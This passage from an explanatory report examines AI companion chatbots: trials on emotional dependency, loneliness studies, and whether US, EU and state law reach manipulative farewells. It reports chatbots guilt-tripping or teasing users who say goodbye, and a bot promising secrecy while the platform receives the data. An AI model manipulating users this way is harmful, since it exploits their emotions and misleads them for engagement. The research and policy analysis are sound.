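In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet over the month, people with the warm versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people with the cold versions, and this sadness grew even as they felt less understood. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in the future. Their emotional and social health was no better.

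Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" diverging from "liking", a pattern that researchers also see in addiction. About 23% of the daily users showed it. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person developed the pattern, a difference of about four percentage points. When people with the warm version also talked about emotional subjects instead of politics, it was one more person for every 11. But "dependency", the researchers' word for this profile, describes trends in people's ratings and is not a diagnosis. Liking and wanting rose together in nearly half of the participants.

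Design therefore matters even for people who never sought a companion, although its average effect over a month was modest. People became most attached to a moderately warm chatbot and less attached to the warmest, which may help explain why clingy farewells annoy people. The warm versions combined humour, simulated emotion, self-disclosure and claims of lived experience, so we can't tell from the trial whether seeming to need care made any difference. The trial also only half supports De Freitas's view of attachment, because greater attachment did not make people measurably worse off but did not bring them the lasting benefit he hopes for either.

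In *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues studied 1,131 adult Character.AI users. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use the app mainly for companionship, and those who did so reported lower well-being. This association was stronger among people who disclosed more to their chatbots when participants classified their own use, but not when the researchers inferred it from how participants described the relationship. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) says that opening up made some people feel worse, but a survey taken at one point in time can't establish that, because unhappy people may have more to confide.

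Loneliness and seeking companionship from chatbots may each increase the other. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a twelve-month study in four countries in which loneliness led people to seek companionship from chatbots, and such use then predicted more loneliness. De Freitas calls the study important but points out that it did not compare these people with people using something other than AI.

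People also don't always set out to find a companion. Just under 12% of the Character.AI users said they used the app mainly for companionship, yet about half described their chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner. Six of Chen and Hiniker's sixteen participants had relationships with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek. One of them was the man who complained about studying and ended up reassuring his chatbot, so a chatbot can appear needy even when its maker doesn't sell it as a companion.

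To separate the two influences properly, researchers would need to follow people from their first conversation, before any attachment has formed. Companies have records of those conversations, but outsiders rarely see them. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that is instead using court documents and simulated conversations between chatbots and artificial users to reconstruct how unhealthy attachments develop.

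## What limits does he propose, and how far does the law reach?

De Freitas's proposals concern companies' conduct because, as he told Boles, he sees the risk in what the company does rather than in attachment itself. He does not want to ban AI companions. He made most of the proposals in an interview with the Harvard Gazette and the last in a conversation with Karpas.

| Addressed to | Proposal |
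|---|---|
| Firms | Plan for crises, such as a user talking about self-harm, and explain those plans in advance |
| Firms | Try updates on less invested users first, such as people on the free version |
| Firms | Help users find a community where they can share their experiences |
| Firms | Reconsider whether to use emotionally manipulative techniques at all |
| Regulators | Make firms explain how they prepare for crises and for the risks of attachment |
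| Regulators | Make firms justify any anthropomorphism (humanlike design) and show that its benefits outweigh its risks |
| Regulators | Define which tactics are acceptable when users do not notice them |

Staged updates would probably not have prevented the distress when Replika removed erotic roleplay. Only subscribers had that feature, so testing the change on free users first would have revealed little. A firm acting on a regulator's order also may not have time for a gradual rollout.

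The proposal on anthropomorphism is more ambitious, because it would make firms justify a humanlike design before anyone had proved it harmful. De Freitas does not say how much benefit would be enough. A firm could cite his own loneliness experiments, in which a caring chatbot helped people far more than an unemotional one. The regulator would then have to weigh a measured short-term benefit against long-term risks that researchers understand less well. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, is stricter. It calls the design of companions inherently deceptive, a view that would leave firms little room to justify it.

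### Does it help to tell people that they are talking to an AI?

Health regulators review few of these apps. De Freitas and Cohen (2024), in *The health risks of generative AI-based wellness apps*, place them in a regulatory "gray area" because regulators do not treat them as medical products, yet users sometimes bring mental health crises to them. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that the line between wellness products and medical devices dates from before AI, when a product's advertised purpose was a better guide to how people would use it.

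In a 2025 article in the journal *NEJM AI*, De Freitas and Cohen described contextual vulnerability, a temporary susceptibility to harm that arises from the interplay between a user and a particular system. For example, a healthy person might download an app to manage stress, find that it replies like a confidant, and tell it something it cannot handle. A firm cannot solve this problem by screening out people who are ill, because this person had no diagnosis. De Freitas and Cohen argue that mental health apps should have to disclose their use of generative AI, since users may otherwise misjudge what they are confiding in. The American Medical Association has also asked Congress for stronger disclosure and oversight of health chatbots, according to Healthcare Brew.

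Legislators have required disclosure much more widely. Maine requires it where a reasonable consumer might mistake a chatbot for a person, and the EU AI Act imposes a similar duty from August 2026, as Tech Policy Press explains. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, thinks this approach rests on a misunderstanding of how people use chatbots. She told Karpas that "very few users" don't know they are talking to an AI, and that knowing it "doesn't change how our brain works in response".

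De Freitas's experiments support Luria's objection, since the AI companion he tested eased loneliness about as much in people who knew it was a bot as in people who believed it was human. But her objection applies less well to wellness apps, the case he and Cohen had in mind, because their users might not know that a language model writes the replies. Most users of companion apps, such as someone who has chosen an AI girlfriend, already know this, so disclosure wouldn't correct a mistaken belief.

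Luria and her colleagues Ruchika Joshi and Adinawa Adjagbodjou have catalogued 37 dark patterns that can occur in chatbots, including general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The catalogue doesn't show how often they occur. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* gives several examples. A Meta chatbot promised to keep a secret, though the platform would receive it. An app called Cute AI offered departing users a choice between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". When OpenAI introduced a pop-up suggesting a break, its two buttons let people keep chatting or say that the reminder was helpful, with no way to say that it wasn't.

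Their recommendations are more specific than De Freitas's. They would let users remove a chatbot's social and emotional layers and see how much time and money they have spent. They would also stop firms from using simulated distress, implied neglect or guilt as default replies to a goodbye. That would cover the needy messages in De Freitas's audit, but may not cover those that arouse curiosity.

### Is "one more thing" illegal in the United States?

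De Freitas and colleagues write that manipulative farewells "align with legal definitions of dark patterns", and they cite the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, and the EU AI Act. In the Harvard Gazette, De Freitas said only that such practices "might already fall" within regulators' powers. The more cautious claim is easier to defend, because the most effective message in his experiments was as mild as "before you go, I want to say one more thing".

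The FTC wording the paper quotes comes from *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*, a 2022 report by the agency's staff. The report explains how officials understand the problem, but it creates no offence and does not bind a court. To win a case, the FTC would normally have to show that a practice is deceptive or unfair under Section 5 of the FTC Act.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect their choices. If the companion does have one more thing to say, however trivial, the hook is hard to call misleading. "I exist solely for you" is easier to challenge because it implies that the companion has an inner life. The firm could still reply that reasonable users know they are talking to software, and Luria's point about disclosure would support that defence.

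A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Congress wrote this test into law in 1994, after years of argument about the FTC's reach. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) describes an early episode, in 1978, when the FTC proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children. The *Washington Post* mocked the idea of a "great national nanny", and Congress cut back the agency's powers.

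Substantial injury is the main obstacle. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, emotional harm alone will not ordinarily be enough, although a small harm to many people can be. The hook kept De Freitas's participants for about 82 extra seconds. If a million people stayed that much longer every evening, the total would be nearly 23,000 hours a night, but the FTC would still have to show that the extra time was an injury. De Freitas has a better argument on avoidability, because people cannot easily guard against a tactic they don't notice. The firm would answer that users can close the app at any moment.

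The FTC's earlier dark-pattern cases usually involved consumers' money or data. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed in 2022 to pay $245 million in refunds over designs that led players into unwanted purchases. Amazon agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement in 2025 over how it enrolled people in Prime and made cancelling difficult. Vizio paid $2.2 million in 2017 after its televisions collected viewing data without proper consent. A farewell hook would fit this pattern if it led to a charge, such as when a companion answers a goodbye by offering a selfie and then asks for a subscription to reveal it.

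In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain, among other things, how they make money from engagement and how they develop their characters. It used its power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose. Of the five commercial companion apps in De Freitas's audit, only Character.AI belongs to one of the seven companies. The FTC has not published any findings yet, which is not surprising, since a similar study of social media and video streaming companies took it almost four years.

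In July 2026, however, the FTC proposed a policy statement warning companies that they risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with certain state laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The proposal could make firms and states cautious, even though a rule against guilt-tripping goodbyes would hardly make a chatbot less truthful. Campaigners can ask the FTC to act, and Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, reports a 67-page complaint about companion platforms, but the agency has no duty to bring a case in response.

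State attorneys general may act sooner, because they enforce their own consumer laws. Several states investigated Character.AI after a wrongful-death lawsuit in 2024 and identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Forty attorneys general then warned in the bankruptcy case that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on children's access. A new owner could also reverse any change that De Freitas persuades a firm to make voluntarily.

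### Is it illegal in the European Union?

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has prohibited certain uses of AI since February 2025, with a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation, and a regulator would have to establish every element in the table.

| Element | Does the curiosity hook meet it? |
|---|---|
| A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Possibly manipulative; not subliminal, because the user reads the message |
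| The aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing an informed decision | Unclear; a curious person may still be making an informed choice |
| A decision that the person would not otherwise have taken | Probably; people stayed longer than after a plain goodbye |
| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Not on the present evidence |

The paper describes the AI Act as covering "subliminal" techniques that override choice or awareness, but omits the requirement of significant harm, which is the hardest element to prove. Intention may be less of an obstacle than the Act's word "purposefully" suggests. The European Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques during training even if its developer did not plan them. This matters because nobody outside the firms knows how their companions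 came to plead with users.

BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report that a Sciences Po law clinic produced with the European consumer organisation, argues that the harm requirement often excludes psychological harm. That reading of the law seems too pessimistic. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, mention psychological health, and the guidelines include psychological harm and allow for effects that accumulate over time. In practice, the difficulty is proving the harm. De Freitas and colleagues leave it to future research whether manipulative farewells cause psychological harm.

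Article 5(1)(b) prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique. A lonely fifteen-year-old falls within that list because of age, but a lonely forty-year-old may not, unless a court treats isolation as a social situation. Contextual vulnerability fits this provision badly because it can affect anyone for the length of a conversation, while the listed vulnerabilities are characteristics or circumstances that the person already has.

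The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an older law, may suit the hook better. It prohibits practices that distort consumers' "transactional decisions", and the Commission's guidance counts a decision to keep using an online service as one. The directive does not require significant harm, but a regulator would still have to show that the message fell short of professional diligence, misled people or put undue pressure on them. BEUC considers the directive outdated for digital products and wants a future Digital Fairness Act to ban features designed to be addictive. In 2026 BEUC still described that act as forthcoming, so it offers users no protection yet.

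### What do the state laws require?

New York and California passed the first two state laws written for companion chatbots in 2025. Neither law contains a rule about how a companion should respond when a user says goodbye.

| | New York | California (SB 243) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | November 2025 | January 2026 |
| Notice that the companion is an AI | To all users at the start, and every three hours of continued use | Where a reasonable person could be misled |
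| Extra rules for minors | None | A reminder every three hours to take a break; measures against sexually explicit images |
| Self-harm | The operator must have a protocol that refers users to crisis services | The operator must have such a protocol and publish it; annual reports begin in July 2027 |
| Enforcement | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day | People whom a violation injures can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual damages, if higher |

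The crisis protocols closely match one of De Freitas's proposals, but the reminders do little about the conduct that worries him most. Character.AI's users averaged about two hours a day on the app, so many would never see a three-hour reminder.

An early draft of California's SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed that requirement before they passed the bill and chose disclosure and crisis planning instead.

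Some states returned to the idea in 2026. Washington's House Bill 2225, due to take effect in January 2027, requires operators to take reasonable measures against manipulative engagement techniques aimed at minors. Its examples include a companion that simulates distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a young user wants to end a conversation. Oregon's Senate Bill 1546 also restricts sending such messages to minors. Mills lists Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 among the laws that restrict what companion platforms can do.

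Washington's example describes the emotional neglect in De Freitas's audit almost exactly, but it does not mention appeals to curiosity, the tactic that worked best. A companion that tells a teenager it has one more thing to say shows no distress, so a court would have to decide whether the law's broader language covers that message. The rule is clearest about needy messages, which users already dislike. *SusBench* (2025), which tested how people and AI agents respond to dark patterns on websites, similarly found that both tended to dismiss overt emotional pressure, while designs that obscured information were more effective. The researchers recommend that regulators concentrate on those designs.

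States have focused on children for political as well as moral reasons. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's technology commission, counts almost 100 chatbot bills in over 30 states in 2026, 16 of which had become law by the end of July. A White House executive order discourages onerous state AI laws but exempts child safety, which led several states to concentrate on minors. De Freitas's experiments involved adults, whom these laws help least.

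The commission lists "conversation prolongation" and "weak disengagement mechanisms" among the design features it associates with emotional risk. It also says there is little evidence yet that such features cause harm across the population. Its concerns overlap with De Freitas's, but this does not show that he influenced it, and no bill or hearing is known to have relied on his work.

JCOTS also rejects separate rules for apps sold as companions, because a general chatbot can pose the same risks. The AI Accountability Lab gives a reason for separate rules in its *Policy Brief on AI Companions*, saying that a firm gains more influence over vulnerable users when it markets a product as a friend. A rule about goodbyes could avoid this dispute by applying to any chatbot that responds when a user says goodbye.

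### Can a legislature write a workable rule?

A legislature could require a chatbot to accept a clear goodbye without pleading, claiming to be hurt or holding back information to keep the user there. It would then not have to define "manipulation" in general. Critics can fairly call that word too vague for a statute, since even De Freitas's audit counts some lines that a friend might say innocently. Firms could test their products against the rule, much as De Freitas tested them. The rule would need an exception for emergencies, since a chatbot should not simply say "take care" when a user's goodbye suggests suicide.

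State rules could also conflict. The American Action Forum, a US policy institute, reports concern in the federal government that differing state rules would fragment the market and raise compliance costs. A single national rule would address this concern, but Congress has not passed one. A requirement to let users leave would also cost firms little to meet, and a firm could follow the strictest state's version everywhere.

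Adults may object that they are entitled to a possessive or dramatic companion if they want one. Linthicum (2026), in *AI Companions*, describes a workshop run by Stanford and the AI company Anthropic, where participants disagreed about when protecting adults becomes paternalism. A default rule would protect users while respecting adults' choices. Companions would let users leave unless an adult had deliberately chosen a character that behaves otherwise, and the adult could reverse that choice at any time.

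Free speech is the most serious objection in the United States. A law against expressions of guilt or loneliness would restrict speech based on its content, and American courts are especially suspicious of such laws. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a wrongful-death case against Character.AI, declined at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties later settled, so the case will not produce an appeals court ruling. States can regulate misleading commercial messages more easily, but a message such as "before you go, I want to say one more thing" may be true.

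JCOTS recommends that laws target design features rather than content. The two are hard to separate in a chatbot, because the design takes effect through what the chatbot says. A legislature could instead regulate how firms build companions, for example by prohibiting them from instructing or training a companion to prolong a chat after the user says goodbye. Such a law would not ban any particular sentence, and it would cover appeals to curiosity as well as guilt. It would not cover clingy replies that a model had just picked up from human writing, and investigators would need to see the firm's instructions and training records to enforce it.
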